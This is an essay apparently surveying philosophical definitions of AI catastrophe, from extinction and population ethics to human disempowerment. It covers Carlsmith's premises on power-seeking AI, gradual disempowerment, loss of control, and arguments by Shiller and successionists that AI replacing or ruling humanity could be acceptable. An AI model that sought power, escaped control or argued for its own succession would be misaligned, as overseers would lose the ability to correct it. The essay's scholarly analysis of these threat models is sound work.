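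Researchers already define AI catastrophes by thresholds to some extent. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* reports the results of a survey of 272 experts across five levels of severity. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) lists three linked Metaculus questions with their forecasts from May 2023. Users gave a 38 percent chance that the population would fall by 10 percent by 2100, a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and a 68 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95 percent. Multiplied together, these come to about 12 percent.

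The main drawback is the demand on forecasters' time. One superforecaster complained that the 2022 tournament's 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. There is also a risk that journalists or the researchers themselves will pick one threshold for the headline or combine several. The 2023 study combined the thresholds in its wider set, and its abstract calls the result "severe negative effects on humanity", which is a value judgement about a list of measurements.

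Adding more thresholds for deaths won't help with an outcome in which nobody dies. In the comfortable dependence scenario, the population is stable, the economy grows and people rate their lives highly, so none of the measures used in 2022 and 2023 to define a catastrophe would register one. Population and output figures wouldn't reflect the suffering of artificial minds either, and the well-being surveys cover only humans.

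Participants in the 2023 study forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some participants said this would not necessarily be a bad outcome, and Rosenberg agreed that the question would also cover a world where people had happily chosen to defer to AI advisers.

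## Human extinction as a definition

The 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological definition, which needs no such number because humanity is extinct only when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions of people would not count as extinction if anyone survived, and neither would the collapse of civilisation. If a virus made everyone sterile, humanity would not be extinct until the last person died.

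Human extinction is about as descriptive as a definition can be, since we can establish that a species has died out without a moral theory. But it covers only one of the six test outcomes, the peaceful succession, in which humanity chooses to end and nobody dies early. Humans survive in the other five, including the lasting dictatorship.

### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves begins by defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. But humanity is certain to die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so Greaves adds the word "premature" to the definition.

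Whether an extinction is "premature" depends on a standard as well as a date. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. If people died out 700,000 years from now, a biologist might say that the species had lasted a normal length of time, while someone who hoped to settle the galaxy would say that it had ended far too soon. "Premature" could be made purely factual by defining it as "before the last physically possible moment", but then even an extinction a trillion years away would count. The philosopher James Lenman (2002) rejects any such standard in *On becoming extinct*, arguing that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity ends. He holds that people have good reasons to want successors, but that these are personal, such as the hope that somebody will remember them and their work.

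Greaves's other objection is to the words "human species". If our descendants evolved so much that biologists classed them as a new species, that would be no cause for worry. The same goes for artificial successors that are sentient and intelligent. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences, gives humans an unusually high capacity for well-being. Intelligence has let them raise their numbers and living standards, and might one day let them settle other planets. Greaves therefore replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

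Choosing the new words involves a value judgement, although they look factual. Whether a creature has experiences is a question of fact, if a hard one. But Greaves picks these traits because they make humans matter morally, and someone who thinks humans matter because God made them in his image would pick something else. The definition also needs a threshold for intelligence and sentience. Chimpanzees and crows are sentient and fairly intelligent, so if they outlived us, a literal reader could say that intelligent, sentient life on Earth had survived. Greaves clearly doesn't intend that, but setting the threshold above crows depends on a view about how much value a crow's life can contain or lead to.

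The last change to the definition concerns location. Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be a catastrophe if people lived equally well elsewhere, but the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation shouldn't make the loss of all life that originated on Earth count for less. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" is a factual term, but the reason for including it is the moral claim that location doesn't matter in itself.

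Even this version fails in a case that Greaves mentions in a footnote. Suppose that AI without feelings replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of beings who live very well. For a while no intelligent, sentient life from Earth exists, so the definition appears to be met, but Greaves holds that this need not be a catastrophe. More fundamentally, she wants large numbers of beings to live good lives throughout the long future, and a definition based on that aim is hardly about extinction.

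*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) repeats a common two-part definition of existential risk. The part about extinction refers only to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't require that life to be conscious, so a galaxy full of intelligent machines that felt nothing would count as survival under that part.

### Rival meanings of "humanity"

Other writers keep the phrase "human extinction" and change what "human" means. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) collects several examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originated on Earth. A joint paper by Greaves and William MacAskill extends the term to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Torres points out that under Bostrom's definition, an AI that killed every human being would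 itself be a surviving member of humanity.

Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants to save the species and the other is content to replace it. In 2025 a *New York Times* columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. According to Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Thiel hesitated, said the question contained many others, and answered yes. He then explained that he wanted technology to turn people into something immortal and very different from what they are now.

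Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, instead narrows the meaning. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and tests the definition on three scenarios. In one, a disaster leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everybody's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. Members of *Homo sapiens* survive in all three, but she concludes that humanity has ended. She says humanity would also end if machines replaced us, however capable they were.

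Her definition could therefore cover a lasting dictatorship if life under it were bad enough. That brings it closer to what most people fear, but a census can't measure whether people are flourishing.

### A war that kills 99 percent

People who accept the plain biological definition and agree that an event meets it may still disagree about how bad the event is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99 percent war was greater, but he thought that the difference between the two wars was far greater.

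With 8 billion people alive, the lesser war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills another 80 million. If only these deaths matter, the gap between peace and the lesser war is 99 times as large as the gap between the two wars. But the total war also prevents the births of everyone who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If each of them counts for as much as a person killed, the gap between the two wars is more than 60,000 times as large as the gap between peace and the lesser war.

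Parfit's answer depends on a moral premise and on the factual premise that the survivors of the lesser war would recover. If they had only a 40 percent chance of recovering, the lesser war would destroy 60 percent of the expected future, and the larger gap would again be the one between peace and the lesser war.

Torres separates the two moral questions by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone, including most people who would like humanity to end, agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering or cut lives short. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks an empty world would be better but accepts reaching it only by people choosing not to have children. A few fringe activists do call for killing everyone, but a definition doesn't need to accommodate them. People disagree about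 whether Being Extinct is bad, and in particular whether it is bad that future people never exist.

### People who never exist

Population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people exist, offers several answers. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with more welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. The total is therefore lower if someone who would have been happy never exists, even if nobody grieves. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, concluded from this reasoning that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

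Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Since never existing isn't worse for anyone, the philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in a world where everybody freely chose to be childless, even if the species ended as a result. Sidgwick and Narveson could have agreed on how humans went extinct and still disagreed about whether the extinction was bad.

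Both positions have well-known problems. On the total view, 2 trillion lives that are barely worth living can be better than 10 billion excellent ones, because their total wellbeing can be larger. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. Person-affecting views have difficulty with decisions that change who will be born. If a country burns all its coal, different couples meet and have different children, who grow up in a hotter world. None of those children can say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Most people still think that the policy wronged somebody or at least made the future worse. Greaves notes that it is not entirely clear what person-affecting views imply about extinction.

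Someone can also think extinction is uniquely bad without adding up anyone's welfare. Parfit described people who care most about science, art and progress towards a just world, and who expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. For them, extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent those achievements.

Other views imply that early extinction might be an improvement. Some philosophers give strong priority to preventing suffering. If one life of constant agony outweighs a million happy ones, then any future in which more than one life in a million goes that badly is worse than no future. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, an uninhabited planet has an advantage over an inhabited one.

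Even a person who holds the total view might welcome extinction because of what humans do to animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, about ten for each person alive. If those animals' lives are miserable enough to outweigh the happiness of the people who eat them, human extinction would raise total welfare. One could reply that people might give up factory farming, in which case extinction would come just before things improved, but careful people could disagree widely about how likely that is.

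These disputes also affect Greaves's broader definitions, which use extinction as a yardstick and include any event about as bad. Greaves concedes that these definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad. People who deny that would need another yardstick, and many of them would still want a word for a permanent totalitarian takeover.

### How the public answers Parfit

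Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people outside philosophy also dispute the premise that extinction is uniquely bad. They put a version of Parfit's question to the public, asking participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and only those participants were then asked whether the first and second outcomes or the second and third differed more in badness. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

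The researchers randomly assigned people to different wordings. One replaced humans with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The last stated that if humanity survived, it would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The main sample was 1,251 British adults. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and, using only two of the wordings, with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

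| Wording | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

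*Share of those asked who found extinction uniquely bad*

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no further information. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The zebra and sterilisation results fit this explanation, because fewer people seemed to focus on immediate deaths when the victims were animals or when nobody died. In the United States, however, the effect of sterilisation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

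The researchers suggest that people who reflected more might come to agree with Parfit, partly because those who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence that the answer to the plain question is a mistake. The plain question doesn't mention recovery, so someone who gives future people full weight but doubts that survivors would rebuild could consistently choose the gap between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying as the greater one. The wording that led the most participants to find extinction uniquely bad guaranteed both recovery and a wonderful future, and was the only one to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Participants may have been responding to any of these details without adopting the total view.

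In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Between 66 and 70 percent said yes, compared with 78 percent of Americans who called extinction bad in the 2019 research. Only 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one bad, which suggests that many of them object to more than the suffering. Their most popular reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

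A quarter of people is too large a group to dismiss as misinformed, and many who agreed that extinction is bad had different things in mind. Most participants assumed that a catastrophe would kill everyone with great suffering, so the surveys are weak evidence of how the same people would judge a species that stopped having children.

### Replacing humanity on purpose

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should want to be replaced by artificial beings. He starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own, even if our choice changes who is born. A country violates this principle if it burns coal for a small gain and leaves later generations much worse off. Shiller finds no good reason to accept this principle but reject its counterpart, that we should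 make future generations much better off when the cost to us is small.

The argument also depends on two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will be able to build minds with every capacity that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. Such minds could live much better than humans and use fewer resources. The conclusion is that humanity should arrange its own extinction, because the land and energy that now support people would do more good supporting these minds.

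Shiller's proposal rules out force and killing. He imagines each generation having fewer children until the last humans grow old in the company of their artificial descendants. He claims that stepping aside would be the decent thing to do, but not that refusing would be wrong. He would also allow a few small human communities to remain for the sake of diversity. If 500 people lived in them, the outcome would count as extinction under the forecasting tournament's definition but not under the strict biological one.

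Shiller answers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make a life meaningful, designers can give artificial beings the right amount of both. Medicine might improve humans instead, but creating new beings would probably be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. He also accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and suggests three candidates: that people can build conscious minds and know that they have done so, that anything valuable about humans is replaceable, and that we owe much to future generations. Doubts about machine consciousness are reasonable, but as Shiller remarks, they leave the moral question open, since the argument would be as strong as before if scientists resolved them.

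Most critics deny that humans are replaceable. An online essay, *Why I am not a successionist*, rests its case on a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to refusing to sterilise family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. Most people think that some favouritism towards family is permissible or even admirable. Shiller, however, regards attachment to the species as a bias like those in favour of one's own race or sex. Neither comparison is obviously right. Finneron-Burns draws on a distinction made by Bernard Williams to defend a similar attachment, arguing that whether humans or robots write the music can matter to us even if it makes no difference to the cosmos.

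Another problem with Shiller's claim that we would lose little by being replaced is that people who badly want grandchildren, or who work on projects they hope later generations will continue, would lose a great deal. Shiller assumes that artificial descendants would serve just as well, which his critics deny.

Some people outside philosophy welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces it to the AI researchers Hans Moravec, in 1988, and Marvin Minsky, in 1994. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Vox reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, and that the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him most people in the room disagreed.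 According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas are gaining momentum, though some of their supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

It can be hard to tell who belongs to this group. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and a reply from the scientist Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, though Musk's sentence doesn't specify what should happen to humans afterwards.

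In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the label "AI successionism" because it hides a larger group. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject separate AI heirs but want transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers, to supplant the biological species. Under the strict definition, both plans could end in extinction. Someone who cares about personal survival will see a large difference between them, since people alive today would carry on in another form only under the second plan.

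### Whose existence counts

The peaceful succession is a catastrophe if *Homo sapiens* must survive, or if humanity requires human bodies, as Finneron-Burns holds. It is not a catastrophe if only intelligent, sentient life from Earth must survive. If a solar storm destroyed all the artificial successors a thousand years later, the storm would be the existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. Under the biological definition, humanity would already be extinct, so the storm would not be a further catastrophe. People who agree on the whole history could therefore date the catastrophe a thousand years apart.

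Another weakness of extinction definitions is that none covers the suffering artificial minds, because neither they nor humans die out. Even Greaves's version excludes them, since it lets artificial minds count towards survival without requiring their lives to be good. If humans then disappeared and only the suffering minds remained, there would be no catastrophe under her definition, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth would continue. Switching the machines off would be a catastrophe, even though it would be an improvement on both the total view and the views that give priority to suffering.

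## Human disempowerment as a definition

Extinction definitions leave out futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Researchers who worry about such futures often define the catastrophe as disempowerment, in which most or all humans lose effective influence over what happens to them and to the world. This might be a descriptive definition that covers both comfortable dependence and lasting dictatorship, since it seems to be a question of fact who controls what. People who agree that humans no longer run the world may still disagree about whether that is a disaster, and even about whether humans lost control or gave it away.

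### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about disempowerment, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), separates the question of whether humans lose power from the question of how to judge that loss. It sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy (65 percent).
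2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
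6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these come to 5.1 percent. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He had also warned that the figures were unstable, because low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

The first five premises are largely predictions about engineering, economics and politics, and their probabilities multiply to 5.4 percent. Someone who accepts all five figures but puts the sixth at 50 percent gets a 2.7 percent chance of catastrophe, and someone who puts it at zero gets no chance at all, though both agree with Carlsmith about how likely AI is to take over the world. If a survey asked them only for the probability of an existential catastrophe, a reader might think they disagreed about what AI will do.

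An appendix to the report shows how easily the two questions can be merged. It shortens the argument to three premises, the last of which is that AI systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", and assigns that premise a probability of 20 percent. The overall probability is still about 5 percent, but the shorter version doesn't show how much of the 20 percent reflects what AI systems will do and how much reflects how bad that would be.

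Carlsmith admits he hasn't thought very much about the sixth premise. The obvious reason to doubt it is optimism about what AI systems would do with the world. Carlsmith is unconvinced that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share the same aims because those aims are right, since a program built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, just because it became more intelligent. He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess, such as the possibility that AI systems would have reasons to cooperate, or would be conscious and enjoy their lives. His 95 percent estimate therefore depends on a forecast as well as a value judgement, and two people could arrive at different figures by disagreeing about either.

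Carlsmith also thinks it matters that the disempowerment is unintentional. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowing what they are doing and why. He worries that humans could lose control before they are mature enough to choose wisely, and he doesn't claim that they have a deep right to power over the systems they build. On this argument, human control is valuable largely because it protects the chance to make a good choice later. Someone who expects people to choose badly however long they wait has much less reason to accept the 95 percent.

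### Losing influence without a takeover

Carlsmith's premises require AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could end up just as powerless without such systems. It holds that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and that AI could end that dependence.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People earn money because their work is useful, and companies make what those people want to buy. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and companies produce for whoever still has money. A company that insists on human managers will tend to lose out to competitors that don't.

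Culture has also depended on people to keep it alive. An ideology that ruined the communities adopting it usually disappeared with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could sustain such an ideology no matter how many people it harmed.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and a state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might hardly depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause harm in another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people get an income, but the government also gains power over them that it didn't have when it relied on their taxes.

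Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and they call it an existential catastrophe. In the worst version, which they call absolute disempowerment, people can't afford food or land because AI businesses outbid them. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. For example, human incomes could double from $100 trillion to $200 trillion a year while the whole economy grows to $20,000 trillion, nearly all of it under AI control. People could then buy twice as much as before but would direct only 1 percent of what the world produces.

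Kulveit and colleagues regard such an economy as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity can no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses. They are less certain about the same change in culture, which they say is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Someone who cares only about how well people live would have the same doubt about the economy. The word "meaningfully" is also a problem, because one percent of a vast economy would pay for almost anything people now want but wouldn't let them outvote whoever controls the other 99 percent.

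*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, questions an assumption common to scenarios of gradual disempowerment, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment might, for example, cut the demand that pays for new data centres. That is a reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment, but it doesn't affect how bad the end state would be.

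### Control of AI and control of the world

Governments and companies more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside human control, according to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. This is close to the European code's description and about as factual, since it contains no moral term and specialists could investigate whether anyone can still direct or stop a given system.

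Humans can lose control of an AI system without being disempowered, and they can be disempowered without losing control of one. A copy of a chatbot that runs unnoticed on a forgotten server is outside human control, but nobody has lost any significant power. Most people could also lose all their influence while every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from loss of general control, where no human can. If a military commander steals a government's AI and uses it to seize the country, the government has lost local control, but general control remains because the commander controls the system.

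*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that most discussions never define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This shifts attention from AI systems to what people can still do. If AI systems accidentally disrupted the food supply, people would lose control in this sense even though no AI had gained any. People could also keep control without being able to direct every AI system, as long as they could still get what they cared about.

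People can have this kind of control at one level and lack it at another, so whether comfortable dependence counts as disempowerment depends on the level considered. The people in that story will almost certainly succeed if they decide to marry, learn the piano or spend a month by the sea, but they can't decide how their society should develop. Two readers who accept the definition and every fact about the case can still disagree about how much control these people have lost. A reader who thinks personal goals matter most will say that they have kept most of it, while one who puts collective self-government first will say that they have lost the most important part.

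### Whose power, over what, compared with when

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people might be disempowered. Domination means that somebody else holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they are deprived of food, shelter or friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Comfortable dependence is a clear case of disenfranchisement and involves little or no incapacitation. Whether it is also domination depends on what makes power illegitimate, and Bales acknowledges that domination is a thick concept.

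A definition must also say who has to lose this influence. Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, means that no human plays a central part in steering civilisation, not even a dictator acting on a whim. A lasting dictatorship therefore doesn't qualify, even if 1,000 people control everything and the other 8 billion control nothing, because some humans still decide humanity's future. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover such a dictatorship either. Although his fifth premise refers to nearly all of humanity, his argument is about AI systems seeking power for themselves, and he explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

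"Disempowerment" could cover both a takeover by AI and a takeover by people using AI. Bales says that a group who used AI to seize power would disempower everyone else, and he excludes that case only because it is outside his topic. A definition could refer to the disempowerment of "nearly all humans" without specifying who holds the power. An ordinary citizen might see little difference between rule by a dictator and rule by a machine if neither could be removed. People who think that humanity as a whole has a future to protect may see a large difference, because a human ruler at least has human concerns and might have a kinder heir.

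The choice of baseline is harder. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as humans losing their "current autonomy and dominance" in relation to other beings and the environment. Humans are dominant as a species now, but most individuals have very little power. A farm worker under an autocratic government might earn $3 a day and never have voted in a free election. If AI systems replaced that government and gave her a comfortable income, she would have more control over her daily life and no less influence over politics, so she would not be disempowered compared with the present.

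Bales defines disenfranchisement relative to the influence humans would otherwise have had. Suppose an AI government takes over from the autocracy a woman lives under. If her country would have become a democracy within 20 years, the takeover has deprived her of a vote, but if it would have stayed an autocracy, she has lost no influence. Applying this baseline requires predicting the political history of a world that never existed, though that is at least a factual question. Another option is to compare her influence with what she ought to have. By that standard she has too little both before and after the takeover, whatever her country's prospects, but the definition then depends on a theory of political rights.

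Humanity has some control over its future and could lose it, even though wars, fashions and financial crises often produce results that nobody chose. Some writers overlook this partial control when they argue that humanity never had control and so can't lose it.

### Handing over a decision and losing it

A definition of catastrophe as human disempowerment has to distinguish handing a decision over to AI from losing control of it. Otherwise, letting software plan a delivery route would count as a small step towards catastrophe. People usually draw this distinction by asking whether the person agreed, or whether whoever now decides has a right to. But consent and legitimacy are moral notions, so a descriptive definition needs another way to draw it.

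The most promising substitute is whether people can take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation, or an interruption of control that eventually ends isn't enough. For example, a patient who can change surgeons has only delegated, and so has a country that can switch off its AI advisers. People who disagree about morality could often agree on whether a society was still able to take back control.

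But this test gives strange results in some cases. Suppose that after ten years of public debate, every adult on Earth votes to irreversibly give an AI system control of all nuclear weapons, because they fear that some later government would use them. Under the test, they have lost control of the weapons, but they would say that they had exercised it. Now suppose that an AI system seizes every government by force and people overthrow it after 60 years. Under the test, this is an interruption, although many people would have spent their entire lives under the AI system's rule.

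It is also unclear what it means to be able to reverse a decision that nobody ever wants to reverse. For example, the off switch might work and be available to any majority, but AI systems run the schools and the news, and no majority ever forms to use it. People have probably kept their power if the systems convinced them with good arguments, but the switch is close to useless if the systems exploited their fears. The vote count is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a standard for fair persuasion, which the European code's category of harmful manipulation also requires.

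Carlsmith's word "unintentional" suggests another factual test, whether people meant to transfer power, but facts about their intentions settle only some cases. In a violent takeover, people clearly didn't mean to, but gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. A shopkeeper lets an AI system choose her stock, a minister asks one to draft a bill, and a lonely man comes to prefer an AI companion. Each of them intends that one step, but nobody intends the combined transfer of power. Even if we knew all their intentions, we would still have to decide whether agreeing to every step amounts to agreeing to the overall result.

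The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe make it doubtful that people freely agree even to the single steps. If the shopkeeper will go bankrupt unless she automates, one person will say that she made a sensible business decision and another that she had no real choice. Measuring the pressure won't settle this, because they already agree about her accounts and her state of mind and disagree about how much pressure a person can be under before her agreement stops counting as consent.

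A test based on a vote still depends on a judgment about legitimacy, even though it looks more objective because officials can count the votes. Suppose 3 billion of 5 billion voters approve permanent rule by AI. The other 2 billion lose power they refused to give up, and people born afterwards never had a say. Someone has to judge whether the majority may bind them. A definition could avoid that question by accepting whatever the law requires, but then a ruler could turn any seizure of power into a handover by rewriting the law.

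Whether a transfer of power can be revoked is almost entirely a factual question, but whether the power was given or stolen is partly a moral one. A definition based only on revocability would cover every permanent loss of human control, including losses that people wanted, and would count comfortable dependence as disempowerment however it came about. Such a definition could be useful to forecasters and lawmakers. People would still disagree on moral grounds about whether it measured the right thing, because anyone who sees no harm in a freely chosen, permanent handover would deny that every case it covers is a catastrophe.

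### Whether a takeover must be bad

Several philosophers treat the value of human control as a separate question. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat an AI system's pursuit of power, its success and any catastrophe that follows as separate steps, each with its own supporting reasons. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity, because people have given it human values. They doubt that people will manage this, but the story is coherent, so an extremely powerful AI isn't by definition a catastrophe for humans.

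Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without leaving humans with less. If one person gains power over another, the second is by definition under the first one's power, but a person can become more able to get things done without making anyone else less able. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more too. AI systems that wanted resources might likewise get them with less effort and risk by trading with people than by fighting them. Bales doesn't conclude that people would be safe, since a trading partner can gain a lot of leverage, and AI systems might also buy up resources that people need. But he thinks that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

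Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is undesirable, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Others add a value judgment after their main argument. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues from the abilities and likely goals of AI systems that they will disempower humanity by 2100, then remarks that this has "immense moral and prudential significance". Most readers will agree, but the remark needs separate support, because a prediction about who will hold power doesn't establish that the change would be bad.

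In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) gives a reason that doesn't depend on how well people would live. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. A dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house is still unfree, because the owner could stop it at any time. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can challenge how it is used and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI, so Sparrow concludes that even a benevolent one would make humans its slaves.

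Under this view, dependence is a disaster even when it is comfortable. The disaster could also begin before anyone's life changed. If an AI system gained the power to overrule every government and then did nothing for a century, humanity would have lost its freedom on the day the system gained that power. People who judge an outcome by how lives go would find nothing wrong with that century.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him from power. If people should never want anything to dominate them, they should hope that God doesn't exist. Many believers and some nonbelievers hope that he does, so they must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also suggests that the loss of freedom under a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

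A committed follower of Pettit could accept the conclusion about God and keep the argument. One could also reply that God is a special case, because a being that is good by definition poses no risk, while engineers might be wrong about a machine. But that second reply gives up some of Sparrow's position, since the problem becomes the risk of mistreatment rather than the power itself. The value of control for its own sake is therefore a contested moral premise. Billions of people have a considered view about living under a benevolent power they can't remove, and many of them welcome it.

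People disagree much less about lasting dictatorship. Followers of Pettit object to power that nobody can challenge, and people who care about welfare expect such rulers to treat their subjects badly sooner or later. The two groups may still disagree about whether dictatorship would be worse than rule by AI. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggests, with great uncertainty, that advanced AI will have better values, by human standards, than the average person. A person who seizes power probably has unusually bad values, but AI systems' values could vary so widely that one that took over might still be worse than a human dictator. The comparison depends on what the new rulers want, which a definition based only on who lost power ignores.

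Human control isn't always good for others either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that controlling oneself is usually good, while controlling other people, as slave owners did, is not. Carlsmith accepts that sophisticated AI systems may one day have just claims to political rights and autonomy. If people granted those claims and AI voters outnumbered human ones, humans would permanently lose most of their influence, and a definition that ignored consent and justice would class this with a violent takeover. A definition based on human disempowerment would also exclude the case of the suffering artificial minds if humans had complete control, even if the minds suffered because people used that control to keep them running.

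## Counting lost options

A definition based on disempowerment has to specify who lost power and, in many cases, whether they agreed to give it up. Another approach is to look at what people can still bring about, regardless of who rules. By this definition, an event is a catastrophe if it closes off most of what people could otherwise have chosen, good or bad. A monk and a property developer want very different futures, but both need options, so both might accept a definition that counts options without ranking them.

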